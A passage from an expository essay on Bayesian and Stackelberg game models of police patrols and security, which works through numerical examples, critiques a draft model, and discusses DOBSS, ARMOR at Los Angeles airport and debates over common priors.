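ξ = (β2 × κ × x^(β1 − 1) / θ)^(1/(1 + β2))

Intensity is therefore proportional to θ^(−1/(1+β2)). If β2 = 0.5, a major group, whose crimes count double, acts at 2^(−2/3), or 0.63, times a minor group's intensity. Its weighted harm is then 2 × 0.63, or 1.26, times the minor group's.

In general, the weighted harm is proportional to θ^(β2/(1+β2)), which for β2 = 0.5 is the cube root of severity. If major crimes were eight times as severe as minor ones, a major group would do only twice the weighted harm of a minor group. The group's response offsets much of the difference in severity that the dispatcher is unsure about.

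Under the formula, adding police deters the group only if β1 is below 1, which means that each additional officer adds less to the chance of punishment than the one before. With β1 = 0.5 and β2 = 0.5, doubling the police in a district lowers intensity by about 21 percent. If β1 is 1, police numbers have no effect on intensity, and if it is above 1, sending more police leads to more crime. Anyone using the model would therefore need a good estimate of β1.

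### One round against the group

Suppose, for example, that β1 and β2 are both 0.5, that κ = 1, that minor and major groups are equally likely in each district, and that the group responds separately to each station's police. A minor group's best response is then an intensity of 0.63 × x^(−1/3), and a major group's is 0.40 × x^(−1/3). Weighting these intensities by severity and averaging over the two types gives an expected harm of about 0.71 × x^(−1/3).

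The calculation starts from the allocation without a group, finds the group's best response, adds the expected harm to the base weights, and then works out the dispatch again:

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station 1 without the group | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Expected harm facing station 1 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Station 1's new dispatch | 0.64 | 1.18 | 2.18 |
| Station 2 without the group | 0.68 | 1.84 | 0.48 |
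| Expected harm facing station 2 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Station 2's new dispatch | 0.70 | 1.77 | 0.52 |

The group is most active where there are few police, so both stations shift slightly toward the districts they had covered most thinly. The largest change is that station 1 now sends all 4 of its units, because the threat of crime has raised the value of police enough to use up the station's reserve.

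The group would respond to these new amounts. After another round or two, the amounts settle at about 0.63, 1.17 and 2.19 for station 1 and 0.70, 1.78 and 0.52 for station 2. These amounts and the group's responses to them form a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. The rounds are steps in an analyst's calculation, and the two sides need not watch each other over several nights.

In this example, knowing the severity would change the dispatch very little, so a police force would gain little from an informer who could report it. Where a station sends one unit, the expected harm is 0.63 if the crimes are minor and 0.79 if they are major. At λ = 3 and a given price, that difference changes the amount sent by less than 6 percent. The effect would be larger with a smaller λ or a larger κ.

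### What the group is trying to do

Hu and colleagues' draft says in one place that the adversary maximises its objective and in another that it minimises it. The expression above has a single lowest point as ξ varies, the interior solution, which a minimising group would choose. A maximising group would instead choose either the lowest or the highest intensity allowed.

The confusion probably comes from the earlier model, in which Hughes and Chen's attacker minimises the planner's payoff by making destinations look less valuable than they are. In the police model, ξ is real crime, which increases the dispatcher's payoff because it makes each officer sent to the district more useful. A group trying to minimise that payoff would commit less crime, which is not what a dispatcher fears.

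We could fix the dispatcher's side by subtracting all the harm that the group does from the dispatcher's payoff, which would then no longer improve when crime rises. The subtracted amount depends only on the group's actions, so the dispatcher's best response stays the same.

The group's payoff formula needs a larger change, because it has no gain that grows with crime. Hu and colleagues describe the payoff in words as gains minus expected punishment, as Becker would. But in a district with no police, both parts of the formula are zero, so the group is indifferent between committing no crime and committing as much as it can.

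The punishment term has a related problem. It measures the chance of punishment for each crime, but a group that commits more crimes also takes that chance more often. If each crime earns g and each solved crime costs the group f, its total payoff is

g × ξ − f × x^β1 × ξ^(1 − β2)

When β2 is between 0 and 1, this payoff falls and then rises as ξ increases from zero, so the group does best by committing either no crime or as much as it can. If the maximum intensity is 1 and β1 = 0.5, the group acts only where x is below (g/f)². A large gang could overwhelm a patrol that might deter a small one.

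With this repair, if a major crime earns twice as much as a minor one and carries twice the punishment, the ratio g/f is the same for both, and the same number of police deters either type. A major group then no longer acts at 0.63 of a minor group's intensity, a figure that came from multiplying only one of the two parts of the group's objective by severity.

The repair also makes the group's payoff non-concave, so the usual theorem no longer guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium. An analyst could restore an interior solution by assuming that the gains diminish fast enough, for instance because thieves run out of good targets, but would have to estimate how fast they do.

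Becker gives another reason for caution about the punishment term, which depends on the average punishment. In the model, doubling the chance of conviction and halving the sentence would leave the group's behaviour unchanged. But Becker reports a widespread view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence. In his theory this implies that offenders like risk, and extra patrols would deter a group of such offenders more than a matching increase in sentences.

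### Errors in the equilibrium, the prior and the updating

The draft also reverses an inequality in its definition of equilibrium. As written, the definition requires a player's equilibrium choice to do no better than the alternatives, when it should require the choice to do no worse. Hughes and Chen correctly state that, at equilibrium in their own game, the planner cannot raise the total payoff by unilaterally changing plans, and the attacker cannot lower it by unilaterally changing the attack. Once corrected, the police model's definition is the usual one for a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

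The example's prior is also wrong. Its three districts give eight types, so a uniform prior should give each type a probability of 1/8, but Hu and colleagues use 1/16, which would suit four districts. If each of the eight types has a probability of 1/16, the total is 1/2 and the expected harm is half of what it should be. In the first round above, station 1 would then send 3.86 units instead of all 4.

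A more serious error is in how Hu and colleagues update the police's prior. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, which is the probability of what the police observed if the group is of a given type. The paper instead uses the size of each type's action, treating an intensity of 0.63 as a probability of 0.63.

Suppose the police start out believing that the group in a district is equally likely to be minor or major, and that a major group acts at 0.63 of a minor group's intensity. If they use the intensities as likelihoods, the probability of "major" falls to 0.39 after one night and below 1 percent after ten. It would fall the same way whatever happened in the district, because the calculation never uses an observation.

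The rule also relies on the group's actions, even though the police in the model supposedly cannot see them. If they could see the intensity exactly, they would not need to update gradually, because the two types choose different intensities and the police would learn the severity in one night.

The police need a signal that is related to the group's actions but doesn't fully reveal them, such as the number of crimes that residents report. Suppose that reports follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of 6.3 a month for a minor group and 4.0 for a major one. If the police initially consider the two types equally likely, three reports in a month would raise the probability that the group is major to about 0.72, and eight would lower it to about 0.2. A group that expected the police to reason this way would have a reason to change its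 behaviour to mislead them, so the full problem calls for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

Reported crime is hard to interpret, however, because it also depends on where the police are. Thaler studied property crime across 87 neighbourhoods of Rochester, New York, using 1972 patrol car records. He estimated that adding police to a neighbourhood increased its reported crime rate. He attributed this to officers noticing more crimes and making it easier for residents to report them, which he thought outweighed any deterrence. This effect is hard to separate from the tendency of police to go where crime is already high, though Thaler's system of equations was meant to do so. If he was right, police who ignored their own effect on reporting would misjudge the group most in the districts they patrolled most.

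### The missing algorithm and the simulations

Hu and colleagues promise a distributed algorithm, in which each station does its own calculations and no central planner needs all the data, but the section that should describe it is empty. Hughes and Chen give such an algorithm for their model. Each source and each destination proposes an amount for the route between them. The algorithm averages the two proposals and penalizes the difference between them, which brings them closer together over many rounds. This method is useful when the destinations have their own limits.

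Police stations could use a simpler method, since only they have limits. Each station starts from its base weights and calculates its dispatch with the exponential formula. It then works out how each type of group would respond, averages the harm using the prior, adds the result to the base weights, and repeats. In the example, each round changed the figures by less than a tenth as much as the round before. Other cases may not converge this quickly. If λ is small, a slight change in expected crime moves many police, and the calculation could swing back and forth.

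The simulations use invented weights and capacities for a city of only three districts. They illustrate how the formulas behave, but provide no evidence that a police force using the formulas would reduce crime. They also do not show whether the method works on large networks, though that seems plausible because the calculation in each round grows only in proportion to the number of station-district pairs.

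*Proactive Policing*, a study in the journal Operations Research, starts by modeling where offenders choose to commit crimes. It uses a multinomial logit model, in which the chance that a crime happens in a given place is proportional to an exponential function of how attractive the place is to offenders. Hu and colleagues' formula for dividing a station's police among districts has the same mathematical form, but its exponential function describes the police rather than the criminals.

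In a logit model, making one place less attractive raises the share of crime in the others, which is called displacement. *Proactive Policing* considers both displacement and the opposite effect, in which the benefits of a patrol spread to other places. In Hu and colleagues' model, by contrast, the criminal group decides on each district separately, so a patrol in one district never drives the group into another. A police force worried about a mobile group would need to link the districts in the model, for example by limiting how much crime the group can commit across the city in one night.

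## The second view: the defender commits first

A patrol that protects one street may send thieves to the next. Police usually count this as a drawback, but on the second view they can also use it. If thieves watch the patrols before they strike, the police can influence where they go by choosing what they see.

Serious attackers have good reason to study a target's defenses before they act. At Los Angeles International Airport, vehicle checkpoints stand in plain view on the roads leading in. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that police have made several arrests of people plotting to attack the airport. The airport's police used to alternate checkpoints between sites, a routine that a patient observer could learn. If police cannot hide their routines, they need ones that still work when attackers know them.

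Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. Paruchuri and colleagues use a small game to show what the leader can gain. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
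|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one more from a than from b. If they choose at the same time, the leader plays a, the follower plays c, and the leader gets 2. But if the leader visibly commits to b, the follower plays d, and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to a fair coin toss between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from c and 1 from d, so it plays d, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The best commitment is to play a with probability 2/3, which makes the follower indifferent and gives the leader 3.67 on average if the follower still plays d.

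*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that the coin toss helps only if the follower knows the odds but not the result. In the game with one patrol and two districts, a group that could see the patrol car each night would strike the other district. The police would lose 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 on average, the same as with no patrol.

### The definition and the two-district game

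A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium is the best defence to commit to when each attacker type observes it and best-responds. In symbols, the defence σ\* minimises

Σ_θ μ(θ) × L(σ, τ(σ, θ), θ) over all σ,

where τ(σ, θ) is the action that gives type θ its highest expected payoff against σ. If several actions are equally good for the attacker, the usual convention is that it picks the one the defender likes best. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium the defender takes the attacks as given. Here the attacks depend on σ, and the defender allows for this when choosing it.

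Suppose the group has watched for long enough to learn the coverage x of district 1. There are three ranges to consider:

| Coverage of district 1 | Minor group strikes | Major group strikes | Police's expected loss | Lowest loss in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | District 1 | District 1 | 2.2(1 − x) | 1.467, at x = 1/3 |
| 1/3 to 3/4 | District 1 | District 2 | 0.6(1 − x) + 1.6x = 0.6 + x | 0.933, at x = 1/3 |
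| 3/4 to 1 | District 2 | District 2 | 2.2x | 1.65, at x = 3/4 |

The best commitment is x = 1/3, with a major group striking district 2. The coverage is the same as in the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, but the police lose 0.933 instead of 1.1. The difference comes entirely from the major group. When it could not see the coverage, it struck district 1 with probability 5/16, where it met the patrol only one night in three. When it can see the coverage, the police can add slightly more to district 1, and the group then strictly prefers district 2, where the car spends nearly two nights in three. At x = 0.34, the group expects 0.68 from district 2 and 0.66 from district 1, and the police lose 0.94.

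As with a known minor group, the police have to resist abandoning a plan that works. They could cut their loss to 0.6 by putting the car in district 2 every night, but only until the group noticed. A written schedule drawn by a computer makes the commitment easier to keep, because officers no longer decide each evening whether to follow it.

A real attacker may also learn only part of the plan. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) concedes that surveillance would probably not reveal the defender's full strategy, which covers a vast number of situations. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the full strategy mostly as a precaution, but notes that an attacker could at least observe how many defenders each neighbourhood has.

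### When ties matter

The best defence often leaves some type indifferent between targets. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) describes the general pattern. For each type and each pair of actions, a flat boundary separates the defences that lead the type to prefer one action from those that lead it to prefer the other. Within each region between boundaries, no type changes target, so the expected loss is linear in the defence and reaches its minimum at a corner of the region. In the two-district game, the boundaries are the points 1/3 and 3/4.

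Theorists call the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the attacker is assumed to break ties between equally good responses in the defender's favour, and a weak one if the attacker is assumed to break them against the defender. In most games this choice hardly affects how well the defender can do, because a small change in the defence breaks the tie, but it does affect how fragile the recommended defence is. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, draw both players' payoffs at random and prove that, with probability one, the best commitment is either a pure strategy with no harmful tie or a mixed strategy to which the attacker has another best response that leaves the defender worse off.

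Their theorem does not strictly cover patrol games, whose payoffs contain many zeros and repeated values, but the two-district game behaves the same way. At exactly x = 1/3, a major group that chose district 1 would raise the police's loss from 0.933 to 1.467. Moving to x = 0.34 removes the tie but leaves little margin for error. A lookout who counts patrol cars for 30 nights will typically misjudge the coverage by about nine percentage points, and could easily conclude that district 1 is the better target.

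The police can gain some safety by going further. At x = 0.4, a major group expects 0.8 from district 2 and 0.6 from district 1, and the police lose 1.0 if it chooses correctly. Any coverage between 1/3 and 1/2 still keeps the loss below the Bayes–Nash value of 1.1, provided that both types see the coverage and respond as the model predicts. Bulinski and colleagues also warn that such adjustments are not always possible. If shift patterns or travel times restrict the schedule, the defender may be unable to break the tie with a small change.

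### What it is worth to know the type

If the police knew the type before committing, they would choose x = 3/4 against a minor group and x = 1/3 against a major one. Their average loss would be 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 4/3 = 0.683, compared with 0.933 without the information. Their patrols against a major group would not change, so the entire gain comes from minor groups, whose expected damage falls from 2/3 to 1/4.

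This holds even if the group knows that the police know. In the Bayes–Nash equilibrium, such a group adjusts its behaviour and cancels the benefit. Under commitment, the police can influence each type separately, and a group that understands this still has no better option than to go along with it. Police who expect to be watched therefore have a stronger reason to pay for intelligence about an attacker's aims.

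How much it is worth depends on the prior:

| Probability of "major" | Loss if neither side sees the other's choice | Loss if the police commit | Loss if they commit knowing the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

At a probability of 0.2, the threats from the two types balance, and any coverage between 1/3 and 3/4 is equally good. The police gain nothing from commitment alone at this point, but knowing the type saves them the most, 0.33. As they become surer of the type, they gain less from learning it and more from being able to commit.

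### Whose prior it is

A group that can see the coverage does not need the prior. Suppose it wrongly thinks that the police consider it almost certainly minor. This mistake would matter if the group could not see the patrols, because it would then expect the car to spend three nights in four in district 1. But a group that has watched the patrols already knows the coverage, so the mistake does not affect its choice.

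The regress of beliefs about beliefs that troubled Harsanyi therefore ends after one step, because only the police need a belief about their opponent. Nobody has to assume a common prior, and the police can keep their prior secret or revise it privately. They still need to know which types are possible and what each type wants.

The argument also assumes that the group learns nothing new about the targets from seeing the defence. If the group did not know which warehouse held the most valuable goods, a patrol car outside one of them would be a clue. The group would then need to work out why the police had put the car there, and its beliefs would matter again.

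### Dividing a budget against unknown preferences

A government can spend any amount on fences, guards and cameras, whereas a patrol car is either in a district or not. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) studies such spending with a continuous range of attacker types. An earlier report with the same title (Bier, 2005) explains the model and its implications for policy.

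The attacker strikes one site. If an attack on site i succeeds, the attacker gains a_i and the defender loses d_i. If it fails, both get zero. The attacker knows its own values of a_i, but the defender has only a probability distribution over them. Spending on site i lowers p_i, the probability that an attack there succeeds, and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The attacker sees every p_i and strikes the site with the highest a_i × p_i.

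With two sites, let P be the probability that a_1 × p_1 is greater than a_2 × p_2. The defender's expected loss is then

P × d_1 × p_1 + (1 − P) × d_2 × p_2

Protecting site 1 reduces p_1 but also reduces P, which sends more attacks to site 2. When attacker types vary continuously, a small change in protection shifts the target of only a few types, rather than a whole group at once. The model has a single equilibrium, in which neither side randomises.

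#### Sites that are too secure

A defender can therefore make a site too secure. Suppose site 1 is worth 1 to the defender, site 2 is worth 4, and an attack on site 2 succeeds half the time. Suppose also that the attacker's valuations of the two sites are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The table shows what happens as the defender protects site 1 more heavily, with the cost of protection left out.

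| Chance that an attack on site 1 succeeds | Chance that the attacker chooses site 2 | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

Some protection helps, but making site 1 invulnerable is worse than leaving it open, even if the protection is free. Bier notes that every site, however important, has a point beyond which more protection hurts the defender. If site 1 were worth 4 and site 2 worth 1, the defender would still not want to reduce an attack's chance of success at site 1 below about 0.06.

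#### Sites left undefended

It can also be best to leave a site unprotected. In an example with the same attacker, the defender has one unit of money, which would cut an attack's chance of success from 1 to 0.37 if it all went to one site. If site 2 is worth at least six times as much as site 1, the defender should spend all the money on site 2. The attacker then strikes site 1 about 82 percent of the time and always succeeds there. Bier argues that occasional small or moderate attacks can be a sign that a defence is working, even though the public might see them as a failure of security.

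*A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* (2024) finds a related pattern in a similar model. If the defender protects both sites, the attacker is more likely to strike the one where the defender's expected loss is lower.

If a defender has N identical sites, each has a 1/N chance of being the target, but the cost of protecting each one stays the same as N grows, so for large enough N the defender should protect none. Bier advises defenders to concentrate on a few especially attractive targets or to make attacks less worthwhile in general, for instance through better intelligence or a credible threat of retaliation. Bier criticises US counterterrorism grants at the time on these grounds. Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the money for state preparedness, regardless of the state's risk, and an official in a rural county in Washington state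 said the county was receiving equipment it would not use.

Raising the attacker's costs can increase or decrease the amount of protection worth buying. If those costs are low, a small increase can make protection more valuable because attacks become easier to deter. If they are already high, a further increase makes protection less valuable because few attackers would come anyway, which is why countries spend little on defending themselves against close allies.

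The result also depends on whether the sites share a defender. If each site has its own, each defender benefits from pushing the attacker towards the other sites, and together they overspend. Two neighbouring police forces could do the same. A central defender would spend less in total and achieve a better overall result, as long as it took the losses at every site into account.

#### Public or secret protection

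Bier and colleagues find that the defender should make its protection public. A defender who moves first can always choose the protection it would have chosen if choices were hidden, and the attacker would respond the same way. The defender therefore loses nothing by going first, and it can usually find better protection.

Even under this argument, some details are better kept secret. Bier's own example is air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some passenger flights. There are too few for every flight, and one marshal cannot be split between flights, so it makes sense to keep secret which flights have one.

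Secrecy may help in other cases too. Hackers often do not know which computer holds the data they want, so a decoy can waste their time. Some hackers enjoy breaking into well-guarded systems, so visible protection attracts them. Attackers may also find it hard to observe the security for a short event until it is too late to change their plans.

The defender has to estimate the distribution over the attacker's valuations. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, asked experts for complete or partial rankings and used these to infer how much weight terrorists might give to different features of a target. Experts may find it easier to say that an attacker would prefer an airport to a bridge than to give each a number, but the inferred weights can be no better than the experts' knowledge of the attacker.

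### One linear program for each plan

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to compute the defender's best commitment when there is one type of attacker. For each of the attacker's actions, their method finds the best defence among those against which that action is a best response. Each of these searches is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The best of the resulting defences is the one the defender should commit to.

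With several types, the same method works on the converted game, in which each of the attacker's plans specifies a target for every type. The two-district game has four plans. Three of them correspond to the rows of the table of ranges above. The fourth, in which a minor group strikes district 2 and a major group strikes district 1, has no solution because x would have to be both at least 3/4 and at most 1/3. The best result from the other three plans is 0.933.

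The number of plans, and so of linear programs, grows exponentially with the number of types. Conitzer and Sandholm also proved that finding the best commitment in a Bayesian Stackelberg game is NP-hard. Conitzer's question of how hard it is to find a Bayes–Nash equilibrium in a simple security game is still open.

### DOBSS, written out

Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) avoids listing the attacker's plans. It relies on Harsanyi's result that the attacker's best plan is also best for each type individually, so it can choose each type's action separately while searching for one defence to use against them all.

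Let i be the district where the car is and j the district where the group strikes. R_θ(i, j) is the police's payoff, here minus their loss, and C_θ(i, j) is the payoff to a group of type θ. The program chooses x_i, the probability of putting the car in district i, and q_θ(j), which is 1 if type θ strikes district j and 0 otherwise. It also uses a_θ, the highest payoff type θ can get.

The natural objective is the sum of μ(θ) × R_θ(i, j) × x_i × q_θ(j) over all types and districts. Multiplying two unknowns makes a problem harder to solve, so DOBSS replaces x_i × q_θ(j) with a single variable, z_θ(i, j), the probability that the car is in i and type θ strikes j. The program then maximises

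Σ_θ Σ_i Σ_j μ(θ) × R_θ(i, j) × z_θ(i, j)

subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Σ_i Σ_j z_θ(i, j) = 1 | For each type, the probabilities of all the combinations add up to 1 |
| Σ_j z_θ(i, j) ≤ 1 | The car is in any one district with probability at most 1 |
| q_θ(j) ≤ Σ_i z_θ(i, j) ≤ 1 | If type θ strikes district j, every combination with positive probability has it striking there |
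| Σ_j q_θ(j) = 1 | Each type strikes exactly one district |
| 0 ≤ a_θ − Σ_i C_θ(i, j) × Σ_h z_θ(i, h) ≤ (1 − q_θ(j)) × M | The district that type θ strikes is a best response to the coverage |
| Σ_j z_θ(i, j) = Σ_j z_1(i, j) | Every type faces the same coverage as type 1 |
| 0 ≤ z_θ(i, j) ≤ 1, and q_θ(j) is 0 or 1 | Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and each type makes a definite choice |

The fifth constraint ensures that each attacker type strikes a district that gives it the highest expected payoff. The inner sum over h is the probability that the car is in district i. Under the left-hand inequality, type θ can get no more than a_θ from any district. M is a large number, so the right-hand inequality has no effect on districts that the type does not strike. For the district it strikes, the right-hand side is zero, so type θ must get exactly a_θ there.

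In the solution to the two-district game, the car is in district 1 with probability 1/3. A minor group strikes district 1 and has an expected payoff of a_minor = 3 × 2/3 = 2. It would expect only 1/3 from striking district 2, and the constraint allows this gap of 5/3 because q is 0 for district 2. A major group strikes district 2 and has an expected payoff of a_major = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

A major group would also get 2/3 from district 1, so the constraints would allow it to go there. The police's payoff would then be −1.467 instead of −0.933. The program maximises that payoff, so it selects district 2 and needs no separate rule for ties.

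The sixth constraint requires the police to use the same coverage for both types, because they cannot tell the types apart. Without this constraint, the solution would have a separate coverage for each type and a loss of 0.683, which the police could achieve if they knew the type.

DOBSS still takes exponentially long in the worst case, but it is usually much faster. Paruchuri and colleagues tested it on random games in which a robber picks a house and a guard patrols two of them. With three houses, the method that solves one linear program per plan could not handle more than seven types of robber in 30 minutes. DOBSS solved games with 14 types in under 10 seconds, and later algorithms are faster still.

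The same tests compared the best commitment with the best Bayes–Nash equilibrium for the guard. The two were equally good with two or three houses, but the equilibrium was about 8 percent worse with four. The advantage of commitment can therefore be small, and in some security games the two defences are the same.

### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

The airport police began using DOBSS in August 2007, as part of a program called ARMOR that schedules vehicle checkpoints. In November they added dog patrols in the terminals. Pita and colleagues give terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals as examples of attacker types, which differ in how much damage they could do, what they want and how they value each target. A well-financed terrorist might have a probability of 20 percent and an amateur 80 percent, but the real numbers and the full list of types are confidential.

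The payoffs also depend on the chance of catching an attacker at each checkpoint, which falls when traffic is heavy. The two sides' payoffs do not sum to zero, because an attacker might gain publicity even from being caught. In the checkpoint game an attacker can also stay away, so the model can represent deterrence. In a published test, one of the attacker types stayed away when there were two or more checkpoints.

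The police could allocate the dog patrols in 784 ways, and each attacker type could choose among eight terminals. The police wanted to model at least four types, and four types make 4,096 attacker plans. The older method would need to solve a linear program for each plan, and in tests on a week of real data it could not solve games with more than two types within 20 minutes. DOBSS solved the four-type games in about 80 seconds, though Jain, Pita and colleagues, in *Bayesian Stackelberg Games and Their Application for Security*, still considered larger problems an important challenge.

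ARMOR draws each schedule at random using the computed probabilities. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint at a particular time, for example because of a tip, and the program warns them if the change conflicts with the strategy. An early version specified exactly where and when the dog teams should go. The officers disliked it, and a looser schedule that let them respond to events worked better.

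Pita and colleagues report three kinds of evidence for the program. The first is a comparison with choosing every site equally often. On one Friday, three dog teams scheduled by DOBSS scored 1.37, while six scheduled uniformly scored −1.47. But both scores are calculated from the model's own payoffs and assume that attackers respond as the model predicts. Under those assumptions, DOBSS finds the best possible score for a given number of teams, so it was certain to do at least as well with equal numbers, but not with half as many. Its win with half as many teams suggests that, if the payoffs are roughly right, treating every terminal alike wastes a lot of protection.

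They also varied the probabilities of two attacker types and found that the recommended checkpoints stayed the same as long as those probabilities were between 10 and 90 percent. This is reassuring for police who are unsure of the prior, although the two-district game shows that a defence can stay the same over a similarly wide range and then change abruptly.

The third kind of evidence comes from the airport. Police made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring in weapons by car, and senior officers said the airport had become safer. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. It is hard to say how much ARMOR helped without knowing how many weapons the old checkpoints would have caught. The randomised trial in Rajasthan is better evidence that moving checkpoints around works, but it did not test whether game-theoretic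 weights improve on a simple rotation.

### Recent models of the attacker's type

Some recent Bayesian Stackelberg games describe types in more detail. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) models the defense of a computer network with honeypots, decoy machines that detect intruders. An attacker's type includes the machine it wants to reach and a skill level, which determines the techniques it can use. A highly skilled attacker might have all eight techniques in the model, and a less skilled one only the least costly. Skill therefore affects both which routes through the network are open to an attacker and what those routes cost.

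The attackers know the layout of the network but not exactly where the honeypots are. In simulations, the share of successful attacks fell to zero within a few rounds, as the defender moved the honeypots in response to what it had detected. Learning, as well as commitment, contributed to that result.

Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, study companies that manage many small power sources, such as home solar panels, as if they were one plant. The company makes small secret changes to the power output of some sources and checks whether voltage elsewhere changes as expected. If it does not, someone may be tampering with the system. The attacker's profile combines aggressiveness, stealth and the kind of attack, and one possible kind is no attack. A police model could similarly include a "no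 group" type to allow for the possibility that nobody is planning anything.

Chen and colleagues pair each attacker's preferences with the number of targets it can strike, and allow any correlation between the two. Their approach would suit a city where the groups that commit major crimes are also the ones with enough people to strike several districts in one night. A model that treated the severity of a group's crimes as independent of its size would give such groups too low a probability, so the police would underestimate the damage they could do.

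## The third view: plan without a prior the attacker shares

If patrols are secret, the equilibrium coverage of 1/3 in the two-district game depends on the group knowing that the police give "major" a probability of 0.4. But the police have not told the group that number, and would be foolish to do so. Critics of Harsanyi's framework object that enemies have no reason to hold the same prior, and even less reason to know that they do.

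Suppose the group wrongly believes it is common knowledge that the police put the probability at 0.1. It then expects the car in district 1 three nights in four. A major group always strikes district 2, and a minor group strikes district 1 with probability 0.72. Police who keep to x = 1/3 lose 0.88 on average instead of the 1.1 they expected. If they know about the mistake, they can put the car in district 2 every night and lose only 0.43. Harsanyi included a numerical example in Part II of how to exploit an opponent's mistaken beliefs.

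The mistake may also be on the police's side. If they put the car in district 2 every night and the group has worked this out, both types strike district 1 and the police lose 2.2.

If the police toss a coin each night in this game, they need no theory of what the group believes or wants. At x = 1/2 they lose 1.1 on average wherever each type strikes, the same as in equilibrium, though they still need their own prior to calculate the 1.1. The coin toss works this well because each type does equal harm in both districts, which will not often be true.

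### Harsanyi's case for consistent beliefs

Harsanyi argued in Part III that differences in belief come from differences in information. He also pointed out that some apparent inconsistencies between players' beliefs are spurious. If two players' beliefs fit no single lottery, the analyst may have left information out of one player's type, and adding it can make the beliefs fit.

Take the inconsistent version of the informer example, in which both types of group put the chance of a report at 1/10. Suppose that one group in five faces a lazy informer, who rarely reports and does so at random, and that only these groups know it. The table then needs four rows:

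| | Report | No report |
|---|---|---|
| Minor group, knows the informer is lazy | 0.012 | 0.108 |
| Major group, knows the informer is lazy | 0.008 | 0.072 |
| Other minor group | 0.088 | 0.392 |
| Other major group | 0.292 | 0.028 |

Groups in the first two rows put the chance of a report at 1/10. Adding the two minor rows together and the two major rows together gives the original table, so the police's beliefs are unchanged. The two sides now disagree only because the group knows something the police don't.

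This is a good reason to look for missing information before declaring two players' beliefs inconsistent, but a weaker reason to assume that all beliefs are consistent. An analyst can often invent information that would explain a disagreement, whether or not the group has it.

If the inconsistency is real, Selten's model, which treats each type as a separate player, still gives a solution. For example, when the group wrongly expects police with a prior of 0.1, the real police are a player whose existence the group has ruled out. Their equilibrium strategy is to keep the car in district 2, and they lose 0.43. But to find this solution, the police must know exactly what the group wrongly believes, which is even more than they need to know about the group's beliefs in a consistent game.

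### Kadane and Larkey against solution concepts

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) made a more basic objection. If probabilities are personal degrees of belief, the police can treat the group's choice like anything else they are uncertain about. They should estimate how likely the group is to strike each district, then choose the patrol with the best expected result. This approach gives them no special reason to play an equilibrium strategy or to assume that the group will.

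Kadane and Larkey thought that game theorists' search for "solution concepts" had blurred the difference between how people should play and how they do play. In their view, it matters little whether a game has two players or many, or whether the players' interests are strictly opposed. Repetition matters more, presumably because it gives the players evidence about each other.

Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all players expect each other to be rational, and that rejecting them means "throwing away an important piece of information". He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations about each other even if they are not fully rational.

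Harsanyi's reply works well against police who forecast crime as if their patrols had no effect on it. If 70 percent of last year's strikes were in district 1 and the police move the car there permanently, a rational group will go to district 2. But police can take the group's rationality seriously without assuming a common prior, because a perfectly rational group that has never seen their files could still be wrong about what the police believe.

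Harsanyi had an answer to this too. According to *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016), he argued that rational criteria, such as simplicity and treating cases alike when nothing distinguishes them, can settle which probabilities a rational person should use. Hédoin objects that in a game these criteria help only if the other side uses them as well. Where a group strikes depends on what it expects the police to do, so police who wrongly assume that it forms those expectations by Harsanyi's criteria will predict it badly.

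### Whether enemies can share a prior

The economist Robert Aumann became the best-known defender of common priors. In *Agreeing to disagree* (1976), he endorsed Harsanyi's argument and proved a consequence of it. If two people have a common prior, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. For example, they cannot give a bank robbery on Friday probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 while both know these numbers, both know that both know them, and so on, because each would treat the other's number as evidence and revise their own.

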